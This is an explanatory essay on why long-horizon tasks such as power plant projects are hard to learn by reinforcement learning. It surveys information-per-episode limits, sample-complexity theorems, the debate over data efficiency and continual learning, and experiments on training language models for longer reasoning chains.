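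Identifying one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so pretraining can supply at most that much information per token. A partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so it gains less from each token. Ord estimated the gain at about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, a model receives at most one bit per episode. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before being scored, it receives at most 0.0001 bits per token.

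Agents' tasks run much longer. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded half the time on METR tasks that took people about an hour and a half, and Ord guessed that it wrote about a million tokens on each one. Training on such tasks would therefore provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ord also cited the software developer Steve Newman, who observed that a model practising on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

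In the power plant example, the forty earlier projects would supply at most 40 bits of information if the only record were whether each succeeded. Specifying the better of two options for each of 3,000 decisions takes 3,000 bits if nothing else is known about them. Almost all the information a model needed to build the plant would have to come from other sources.

One bit is also the best case. If attempts succeed with probability *p*, the average information in an outcome is

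−*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

| Chance of success | Information per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 |

When a model succeeds in 0.1% of its attempts, each success is very informative, but the other 999 attempts in a thousand reveal almost nothing. A developer who updates the model after every 64 attempts would see no successes in 94% of the updates. Showing the model the right answer would give it about 10 bits of information each time, which is why demonstrations are valuable for tasks that a model rarely completes.

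Errors compound over long tasks, which lowers the success rate and makes the problem worse. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 693 steps. On a task ten times as long, its chance falls to about 0.1%. Each attempt provides about a ninetieth of the information and takes ten times as many steps, so the information per step drops almost 900-fold.

Developers avoid this by keeping tasks near the limit of what the model can do. Pretraining gives the model some chance of success at the start, and the developer lengthens the tasks as the model improves. In games, a model can play against a copy of itself and win about half the time at any level of skill. To do the same for power plants, a developer would need a series of projects of gradually increasing size and difficulty, with enough scored attempts at each level.

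The same formula implies that high reliability takes many attempts to learn. An outcome provides as little information at a 99.9% success rate as at 0.1%, because the result is almost always the same. Ord noted that this could be a problem if training a model to be more than 99% reliable requires practice on tasks it can already do.

### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

Reinforcement learning has produced large improvements in mathematics and programming, sometimes within the first ten updates to a model. It should have achieved very little if bits of information were all that mattered.

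Ord pointed out that these figures are only upper limits on what a model could learn. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit, although a model may not be able to extract much more than that. Bits also differ in value. Pretraining text includes the exact wording of careless forum comments, whereas knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful.

A fuller explanation is that pretraining and reinforcement learning train a model to do different things. In pretraining, every token pushes the model towards better prediction of text, and most of those pushes are unrelated to completing a particular task. Reinforcement learning gives the model very few bits of information, but all of them concern success. Pretraining may therefore provide useful information about the task that still gets lost among corrections about everything else. This would also explain why developers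 usually gain less from training a model to imitate its own successful attempts than from reinforcement learning, since imitation corrects the model on every token, including the many that made no difference to the result.

On this account, reinforcement learning works because a pretrained model needs only a small change. It already understands language and the subject, so a few bits of relevant information can make it reliably use an ability it used only occasionally. By contrast, OpenAI's Dota 2 system started from scratch and, according to Cotra, trained on 7,000 subjective years of play. The explanation weakens the bit-count argument for tasks a model can nearly do, but not for tasks that require a lot of new knowledge.

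Developers increasingly fill this gap with "mid-training", which continues pretraining on examples that resemble the work they want the model to do. If such examples exist, mid-training can supply far more bits of information than outcomes do. Developers can produce examples in bulk for coding, but for power plants they would need detailed records of how people made decisions, which even Flyvbjerg's collection lacks.

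Ord offered a different reconciliation. He suggested that reinforcement learning makes models much better at the tasks developers choose but does little for other tasks because it provides so little information. DeepMind's early game-playing systems fit this pattern, since training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, gave models skills that their developers hadn't expected. If Ord is right, scaling reinforcement learning on code further would improve coding much more than project management. Ord presented this as a hypothesis, and training experiments can test it.

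### Length and the number of attempts

Researchers have also proved theorems about how many examples a learner needs as tasks get longer. The results range from growth with the square of the length to no growth at all, depending on what the learner can observe and how the task is structured.

The most pessimistic result is a theorem about imitation. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates it from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose a learner copies an expert and makes a mistake on a share ε of steps in the situations the expert would meet. Over *T* steps, the learner can average as many as *T*²ε mistakes, because one mistake may lead to a situation that no demonstration covered, and the learner may then keep making mistakes until the end. For 3,000 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, this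 upper limit is 900 mistakes per run, compared with an average of 0.3 if errors were independent.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, in which the learner acts for itself, an expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the learner trains on all the corrections collected so far. The extra cost then falls to about *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the car-racing game they used as a test, an expert can soon steer back onto the track, so *u* is small. Badly placed reactor foundations could cause problems until the end of a project, which would make *u* large and remove most of the benefit.

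Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that imitation from recorded demonstrations can do much better. They analysed learners that minimise logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in language-model training. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall after *n* demonstrations is at most about

*R* ln(*N*) / *n*

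where *R* is the range of possible total rewards and *N* is the number of strategies the learner is choosing among. Length doesn't appear. A demonstration tests a candidate strategy at every step, so a longer one gives more chances to rule out a wrong strategy.

This depends on two conditions, which determine how the number of demonstrations grows with length:

| | Same rules at every step | Separate rules for each step |
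|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range | No growth | In proportion to length |
| Possible reward grows with length | In proportion to length | With the square of length |

Foster and colleagues tested the favourable case on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the same number of demonstrations, the shortfall did not grow as tasks got longer, and in the Atari game it shrank slightly. Results for text generation were less clear.

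Even the favourable case requires many demonstrations if the learner starts with many candidate strategies. With forty recorded projects and an acceptable shortfall of 10% of the reward, ln(*N*) can be at most 4, so the learner can choose among about 55 strategies, ignoring constant factors. Pretraining would first have to rule out all the others. The theorem also applies only if the expert's strategy is among the candidates. Even perfect imitation only matches the expert's performance, which is a low standard when most large projects run over budget.

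A learner that acts for itself can discover better strategies than any demonstrator's. In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes such a learner needs must grow in proportion to their length. Others soon disproved this, and Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, found an efficient method whose needs barely grow at all. If a task has *S* possible states and *A* possible actions, and the total reward per episode is at most 1, their method gets within ε of the best possible reward in about

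*SA*/ε² + *S*²*A*/ε

episodes, multiplied by factors that grow only with logarithms, including the logarithm of the episode's length. Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, removed even the logarithm, but their method's needs grew exponentially with the number of states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, avoided that exponential growth and kept the *SA*/ε² term, at the price of a larger second term. That matters less as the learner completes more episodes.

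These results are compatible with Ord's limit of one bit per episode, which applies to what a model can learn from the outcome alone. The learner in the theorems also observes every state along the way, so a longer episode gives it more evidence about what each action leads to. It can use that evidence to plan, even if the final reward is a single pass or fail. Engineers, too, learn a great deal from a project before it ends.

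The theorems assume that an action has the same effects at step 10,000 as at step 10. Zhou and colleagues note that if those effects can change from step to step, the number of things to learn grows with the length of the episode, and some dependence on length is unavoidable in general. A power plant project moves from design to purchasing, construction and testing, and what a team learns about one phase may not apply to the next.

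The theorems also assume a limited number of states that the learner can visit repeatedly. No method can guarantee success in the worst case with fewer than about *SA*/ε² episodes. That is around 2,000 episodes with ten states (*S*), two actions (*A*) and a tolerance (ε) of 0.1, and a million with 1,000 states and ten actions. Prior knowledge could reduce these numbers greatly, but the theorems all assume that the learner starts out knowing nothing about how its actions change the world.

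Finally, even if the number of episodes stays constant, total experience grows in proportion to their length, as in Cotra's formula. Two thousand one-minute episodes take 33 hours one after another, while 2,000 seven-year projects take 14,000 years. Running all the projects at once would cut the wait to seven years, but the learner couldn't use the results of one project to decide what to try in another.

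## The case that scarce data and real-time delays cannot be scaled away

Critics of scaling argue that current models learn too little from each example and that making them larger won't change this. They also argue that the evidence about a bridge or a new drug doesn't exist until the bridge has aged or the trial has reported, so even an ideal learner would have to wait. If a model needed 2,000 seven-year projects to learn from, a better learner might need only 20, but it would still have to wait seven years for the first result.

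### How much data models need

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Amodei, Douglas and Bricken, argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that it isn't clear that sample efficiency in training has improved much. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, because it finds good attempts for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so developers also buy demonstrations from human experts. Patel writes that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each practice task.

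Patel compares this with what people need:

| Skill | A person | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million tokens by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
| Driving | About 20 hours of practice | At least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the driver's first 16 years |
| Controlling an unfamiliar robot arm | Hours | Millions of hours of demonstrations, which are still too few for complex, open-ended tasks |

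The language figures differ by a factor of between about 50,000 and a million.

Patel also infers that data is important from how quickly followers catch up. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A follower can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but can't copy the leader's training methods that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if methods drove most progress. This is weak evidence, because methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

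His follow-up essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, offers a better test. Computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) is easy to check, because either the right item arrived or it didn't. Yet Patel observes that models have improved at it much more slowly than at coding. He thinks one neglected reason is that developers can't have models practise it in bulk. They can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying out its checkout page. Patel mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, and expects rapid progress once AI can build faithful copies of websites. The slow progress so far suggests that a quick check isn't enough without repeated practice, and a power plant project allows neither.

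### Prior knowledge and size

An online essay, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, disputes the comparison with people. Before the first driving lesson, a teenager has spent years learning to see, move and predict what others will do. The essay cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise a ladder or a key. People took more than 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the original. They were faster at the original because they already knew how ladders and keys work.

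Children also take in sights, sounds and other sensory input, which Patel estimates would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. The essay's own estimate is high enough to match the amount of text used to train the largest models. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence without much of that input. He also doubts that evolution supplied the missing training, because the genome is far too small to hold the parameters of a large model.

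Prior knowledge should help a pretrained model too, so it's more informative to compare how much data people and models need to learn one more skill. Patel points out that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas even a pretrained model needs a huge amount of expert data. But a model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example in its prompt. Both observations fit Amodei's view that models learn slowly in training but quickly from their context.

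Size might also explain part of the gap, since larger models need less data. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law gives a model's error in predicting text as

error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term. When a developer has divided a computing budget between parameters and data in the best way, the middle term is β/α times the last one. With infinitely many parameters the middle term would vanish, and the last could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the total error. The data needed would fall by a factor of

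(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that saving is a factor of 8.5, which Patel gives as about ten. The essay puts the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses at about 15 times the rumoured size of one of the largest models. By the same formula, a model 15 times larger would need about a quarter of the data. Both savings are far smaller than a factor of thousands.

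But the formula describes average error in predicting text, and a small reduction in that error could make a model much better at picking up new tasks from its context. The formula also doesn't account for changes in how models learn. EfficientZero V2, for example, is a game-playing system that learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves and practices using those predictions. After the equivalent of two hours of play, its average score on a set of Atari games is above the human baseline. But it still does badly at some of the games most like a long project, where rewards are rare and depend on long exploration.

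Driving is a poor test of the learning method, because the software has to run on the car's onboard computer. Tesla's has room for about 32 billion parameters, according to the essay, over a thousand times fewer than the brain has synapses. In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that no known general method could learn from 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then drive after 30 hours of practice. If one existed, he argued, somebody would have used it instead of what Waymo and Tesla do. The essay's author agreed that a few ideas are missing, but gave 60% odds that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with some ordinary refinements, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving.

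### Learning on the job

Patel notes that new employees often take six months or more to become useful, even when they arrive fully trained. They are learning how the organisation works, how to cooperate with colleagues and what usually goes wrong. No developer has that information when training a model. A model that could keep learning after its release could pick this up as it worked and retain it. Patel says AI companies now use 30% to 50% of their computing power to run models for users, and almost none of that work improves the model.

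Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* presents a stronger version of this argument from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always need updating. They have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in being right.

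Believers in scaling reply that a model could keep those six months in its context, without any change to its parameters. Patel accepts that learning in context is efficient, but objects that it takes a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model, uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context. Training stored only about 0.075 bits in its parameters for each token of training data, some 35 million times less. Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, an engineer would encounter about 25 million words at work over seven years, which would take up at least 8 terabytes in Llama's context. Newer designs store context more compactly, and Patel doubts that architecture is the main obstacle.

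Patel is more worried about whether models can use so much context well. Amodei told him that a model may perform worse when its context is longer than those it was trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that reinforcement learning on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he concedes he may be reading too much into the remark. A model also loses what it learns in context when the session ends, unless someone saves it.

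Moving those lessons into the parameters brings back the need for data. The coding tool Cursor updates its autocomplete model using more than 400 million requests a day, all for the single task of learning whether users accept a suggested edit. A single project produces far less data.

Patel's preferred remedy is on-policy self-distillation. Developers take a model that has the full record of a work session and train a copy without the record to make the same predictions. The copy gets a correction on every token and needs no outcome reward, so it isn't limited to learning one bit from a whole episode. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work beside someone for a week and receive a thumbs up or down, with the lessons from approved sessions going into the shared model.

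Self-distillation would help a model learn how an organisation works, because mistakes about whom to ask or where to file something usually show up within days. It would help much less with choosing a pump, because the thumbs up comes after a week and the pump fails in the sixth year. By then, the shared model would have been trained on the original model's conclusions from that week, including the mistake.

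AI still has an advantage over people because its copies can share what they learn. An engineer with a forty-year career sees at most five or six seven-year projects from start to finish, while one model could work on every plant under construction and remember them all. But forty plants produce only forty outcomes, however many copies work on them. Plant owners would also have to agree to share their records, which would help their competitors.

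### Tasks with no record to learn from

Even a perfectly efficient learner needs data, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most valuable tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. People write plenty of descriptions and advice but rarely record the steps they took. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work. Reed likens most training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. He finds that Claude writes persuasively about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

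Some of the missing information doesn't exist anywhere yet. For example, customers reveal their preferences only when they choose between real products. Reed concludes that AI will have to gain most skills by working in the economy, slowly and at considerable expense. He doubts that researchers in a closed data centre could even invent a much better method of continual learning, because they would need a varied set of real problems to compare methods. Cotra had a similar reason for taking year-long horizons seriously.

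Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and the claim fits some parts of a project better than others. The usual reply is that a model with enough general understanding wouldn't need trials. Patel describes AI companies as betting that a model trained on enough varied tasks could have taken $100 million in 2002 and built SpaceX. General understanding does replace trials in much of engineering. Engineers don't need to build a thousand bridges to find out how much weight a beam will hold, because the same physics applies to every bridge.

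Deduction from theory works less well when something still has to be measured, such as how fast a new alloy corrodes inside a reactor. A model may identify the right measurement and still have to wait for the result. It also can't deduce from physics what a regulator will demand in four years or whether a contractor will go bankrupt. Even a model that is good at predicting people's behavior can only estimate how likely these events are, because the decisions behind them have not yet been made.

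### Waiting for the world

Concrete takes just as long to set, and patients in a trial age at the same rate, however fast an AI thinks. More broadly, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in AI's capabilities. They contrast this with the belief that superintelligence will remove such obstacles, which they say many heads of AI companies express when they predict a century of progress within a few years.

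They concede that advanced AI is a transformative technology, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They think institutions can change, and call for serious reforms. In their example from medicine, which Neely (2026) summarises in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether people can redesign the trials.

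Some of the waiting is useful, because trials in real hospitals take longer than internal tests but can reveal failures those tests miss before doctors rely on a tool. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal validation and then failed in hospitals.

Kapoor and colleagues write about how fast society changes, which is a different question from whether AI can do a long project well. An AI could manage a power plant project very well even if the project still took seven years. The long wait would limit the AI's skill only if it had to see how projects turn out in order to improve.

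In that case, the pace of learning depends on the part of a project that computation can't shorten. Suppose that four of the seven years go to construction, testing and licensing. If AI did all the design and planning instantly, a project would still take four years. Over 28 years, developers could build seven successive generations of plant instead of four, using what they learned from each to improve the next. Licensing reform could add a few more generations. A fault that appears only after twenty years of operation would still remain hidden for most of those 28 years.

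Building forty plants at once, with deliberately varied designs, would reveal more in each generation, but the builders would have to choose every design before seeing any results. If all the designs relied on the same mistaken assumption, such as how long a seal lasts, all forty plants would share the flaw. This approach would also require enough demand for forty plants.

Planners can sometimes get feedback sooner by choosing a different project. Solar farms consist of repeated modules, so builders can see how the first ones perform before installing the rest. This faster feedback may explain part of the advantage that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found for such projects. An AI that was good at planning might prefer these designs because they would leave it fewer things to learn slowly. This option isn't available for a tunnel, which can't be used until it is dug all the way through.

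### How people learn from slow results

People face the same delays, and they don't learn well from late feedback either. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, because Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment has to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert needs prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also say that expertise requires immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task.

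Firefighters and nurses in neonatal intensive care often meet both conditions. Experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed it. Corporate mergers may fail both. Even if there were clues that a merger would turn out well, *Expertise*, a set of teaching notes, questions how many chances with clear feedback a manager would get in a career.

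An expert can also be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", as Kahneman and Klein put it. Success with the short-term judgements makes them overconfident about the long-term ones. A model that has practised mainly on checkable tasks could become overconfident about long-term judgements in the same way.

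The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts forecast political and economic events over long periods. According to Kahneman and Klein's description of his 2005 study, it was clear after about fifteen years that highly educated specialists had predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the environment, arguing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast. If they are right, more data or a better learner would help very little with such questions.

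Engineering is more predictable than world politics, and engineers use calculation as well as intuition. Kahneman and Klein also list engineers among the professionals who tend to know the limits of their expertise, helped by standard methods and clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore apply best to the parts of a project that engineers can't settle by calculation, such as whether to trust a contractor's schedule.

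For those parts, simple statistics may beat experienced people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and worse in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Rules can use weak clues that people miss, and they apply them consistently. In one experiment, a researcher fitted a formula to each of 29 clinicians' own diagnoses, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. But a rule needs a body of similar cases, a clear measure of success and conditions that don't change much. In a power plant project, few decisions apart from the budget meet these requirements.

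All this makes the gap between AI and people on long projects smaller than Patel's million-fold figure suggests. An engineer who sees five or six projects finish can't have learned most of the job from their outcomes. Engineers also rely on tests, textbooks and design codes, which models can use too. People's sample efficiency gives them a larger advantage in learning how a particular organisation works, where the data is private and the feedback arrives within days or weeks.

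Slow feedback holds back both people and AI on large projects, but it doesn't hold AI back on code. A model could therefore match human project managers and still be much worse at projects than at programming. The owners of large projects would then still face many of the overruns they face now.

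## Does training on short tasks produce skill at long ones?

Developers have plenty of short tasks that can be scored quickly, but few long ones. If training on short tasks makes a model good at long ones, the shortage of long tasks matters much less. In Cotra's calculation, changing only this assumption changed the estimate of training compute by a factor of more than ten million. Several groups have since tested the assumption by training models on tasks of adjustable length.

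### A thousand times more data

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying anything itself. A model that had to learn from the records of finished power plants would be in a similar position, except that Park and colleagues could make their record as large as they liked.

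The researchers used four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two sizes of a button puzzle called Lights Out, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. The model had to learn how to reach particular goals from records of robots moving cubes, pressing buttons and wandering the maze at random. The largest records contained a billion steps, 1,000 times as many as researchers normally use. The researchers gave the model the exact positions of objects instead of camera images, and removed goals that differed too much from anything in the data.

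None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely with the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. Making the network up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved results on some tasks but didn't lead to mastery of any of the hardest ones. The same methods solved versions with fewer objects, using the same kind of data.

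Using fewer cubes makes a task simpler as well as shorter, so Park and colleagues built another task in which they could vary only the length. It works like a combination lock. The agent moves along a row of positions, each with two possible actions. The right action takes it one position forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start.

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each position, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there. The standard method trains the estimate *V* for one position towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next position:

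*r*₁ + *V*(next position)

Any error in the second estimate passes into the first, then into the one before that, and so on back to the start. With *n*-step returns, the method adds up *n* recorded rewards before it relies on another estimate:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ + *V*(position *n* steps later)

In a lock with 4,096 positions, the standard method links about 4,096 estimates, while 64-step returns link only 64. If every link adds the same bias, the total bias falls 64-fold. In the experiment, the standard method got worse faster as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, and its errors increased with distance from the goal. Enlarging the network helped little or not at all. 64-step returns helped much more, even with a network of the original size.

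*N*-step returns include the rewards for whatever the recorded agent did during those *n* steps, so they work well only if its behaviour was close to optimal over short stretches. Most large engineering projects run over budget, so records of them may not meet that condition.

Choosing actions also gets harder as the goal gets farther away, because the right first move can depend on the layout of the whole maze. In a hierarchical policy, the upper part picks a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead and the lower part picks the actions that reach it, so each part has a simpler relationship to learn. Park and colleagues combined this with longer returns in a method called SHARSA, which proposes several subgoals similar to those in the data and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

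Longer returns and hierarchical policies helped on different tasks. On the cubes, for example, no method had any success without a hierarchy. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them, even with a billion steps of data. SHARSA's hierarchy has only two levels, so it reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't stop it.

These results count against the idea that more data and larger networks are enough by themselves. They are weaker evidence about language models, because the robot networks had no pretraining. The language-model experiments described below also avoid long chains of estimates. Most score each complete attempt and compare it with other attempts at the same task, which removes one source of error but does not solve credit assignment.

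### The same puzzle with more moves

In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in language models. They kept the rules and the reasoning behind each decision the same and changed only how many actions a task required. The tasks included web navigation, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour, and Sudoku, where the number of empty cells sets the length.

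Training became unstable on longer tasks, even though no single decision was harder. Labindex's *horizon length*, a short note on the study, describes collapses in performance. The researchers mainly used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, but also checked their findings on a 4-billion-parameter model. They attribute the instability to how rarely the model completes a solution and to the difficulty of credit assignment. For example, if the model fills 49 cells correctly and gets the last one wrong, a pass-or-fail score penalizes all 50 moves.

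The researchers stabilised training by letting the model take macro actions, which combine several moves in one turn, or by dividing the puzzle into subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 box. Both changes shorten the effective horizon, as in the robot experiments. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that training with rewards for milestones raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success rate at web navigation from 6.4% to 43.0%.

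Kim and colleagues found that models trained on shorter versions of a task could often solve longer versions without more training. They call this horizon generalisation. According to WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, models trained on Sudokus with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45.

Compounding errors alone could explain much of this. A model that solves 90% of puzzles with 25 empty cells gets about 99.6% of moves right, if errors are independent. At that accuracy, it should solve 83% of puzzles with 45 empty cells. Skill carries over because the longer puzzles require more of the same kind of move. WisPaper also notes that the models struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique that wasn't in their training.

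Subgoals are harder to use when one stage affects the next. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a bottle well enough to fetch it but in a way that makes pouring impossible. The paper's system completed 88 tasks at least once, but only 11 in all ten trials. A power plant's design team can likewise meet its deadline with a layout that leaves inspectors unable to reach parts of the plant five years later.

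### Chaining school mathematics problems

A developer with only short tasks can also join them into longer ones. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) linked school-level word problems so that the answer to each supplied a number in the next. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on single problems first, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The model saw the whole chain at once and earned a reward only if its final answer was right. The researchers compared this curriculum with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

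| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Random mixture of lengths | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Rising from one to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

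Training the model on single problems improved its accuracy on them but barely affected its accuracy on chains of problems. This is evidence against the simplest form of the scaling argument, in which a model that gets more accurate at short steps automatically becomes able to complete longer tasks. The original model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it would have solved 39% of five-problem chains, but it solved only 3.6%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that solving long chains requires a separate skill, which includes keeping track of intermediate results.

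The rising curriculum improved that skill. Accuracy on chains of five problems, compared with what independent errors would give, implies that the model's chance of getting from one problem to the next without an additional error rose from about 55% to 68%. That is still poor, and the model solved only 2% to 4% of chains longer than any in its training. *R-Horizon* (2025), which also joins existing problems into chains, found that models performed well below what their accuracy on single problems would predict.

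The training seems to have improved more than the model's ability to answer chained questions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students, the model's score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems alone. Its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, although its geometry score fell slightly. Even with 128 tries at each of the longest chains, the original model did much worse than the trained one. Motwani and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned something new.

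They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a curriculum needs exponentially fewer attempts than training on full-length tasks from the start. Suppose a task has *H* steps and the model gets step *j* right with probability *q*ⱼ, provided all the earlier steps were right. It earns a reward with probability

*s* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_H

With *N* attempts, the strength of the training signal relative to the noise is proportional to *Ns*. If each *q* starts at 0.5 and there are 20 steps, about one attempt in a million succeeds, so a useful update takes about a million attempts, and each extra step doubles that number.

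With a curriculum, the model practises step *k* only after it has nearly mastered the earlier steps, so it usually reaches step *k* and the reward depends mostly on what it does there. To finish all 20 steps half the time, it must reduce its error rate on each step to about 3.5%. The number of attempts per update is then roughly one divided by that error rate, or 29, ignoring constant factors. This number grows in proportion to the number of steps, *H*, instead of exponentially. Rewarding every step separately gives about the same advantage.

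The proof assumes that training on short chains doesn't improve the special skill needed for longer ones, and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. It also requires a scored task of every intermediate length. Those are easy to supply with word problems, but not with a project like building a reactor, because half a reactor can't be tested to see whether the whole one would have run on budget.

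The exponential growth in the number of episodes also applies only to a learner that uses the final reward alone. The learners in the theorems use more than that, and the number of episodes they need hardly grows with task length.

### How the cost rises with depth

In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (earlier titled *Can RL Teach Long-Horizon Reasoning to LLMs?*), Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra training longer tasks require. Their ScaleLogic system generates logic problems. The model reads a list of facts and rules, such as "if Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, then Alice is a mammal", and picks the one conclusion out of four that follows from them. Length here means depth, the number of levels of reasoning between the facts and the conclusion.

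The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B until it answered 90% of new problems correctly. The number of training updates *T* followed a power law in the depth *D*:

*T* ∝ *D*^γ

The exponent γ depended on how rich the logic was and on the order of training. The last column below shows what each exponent would imply for problems ten times as deep.

| Logic | Training problems | γ | Updates for ten times the depth |
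|---|---|---|---|
| "If-then" rules only | All depths, mixed | 1.05 | 11 times as many |
| Adding "and" | Gradually deeper | 1.33 | 21 times |
| Adding "and" | All depths, mixed | 1.70 | 50 times |
| Adding "and" | Deepest only | 2.36 | 229 times |
| Richest, with "not", "or" and "for all" | All depths, mixed | 2.60 | 398 times |

Power-law growth is much more favorable to scaling than exponential growth. Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that poor long reasoning isn't a fundamental limit of current models. But power-law growth is still steeper than Cotra's formula, in which the number of samples stays constant as tasks get longer. The amount of work can also grow faster than depth. A conclusion that depends on two premises needs a chain of reasoning for each, so a proof twice as deep can contain far more than twice as many steps.

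Training only on the deepest problems didn't show the exponential growth that the *h1* proof predicts. One possible reason is the multiple-choice format. Ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%, so partial progress still raises the expected reward. On a chain of word problems, the model gets no reward unless the last number is right.

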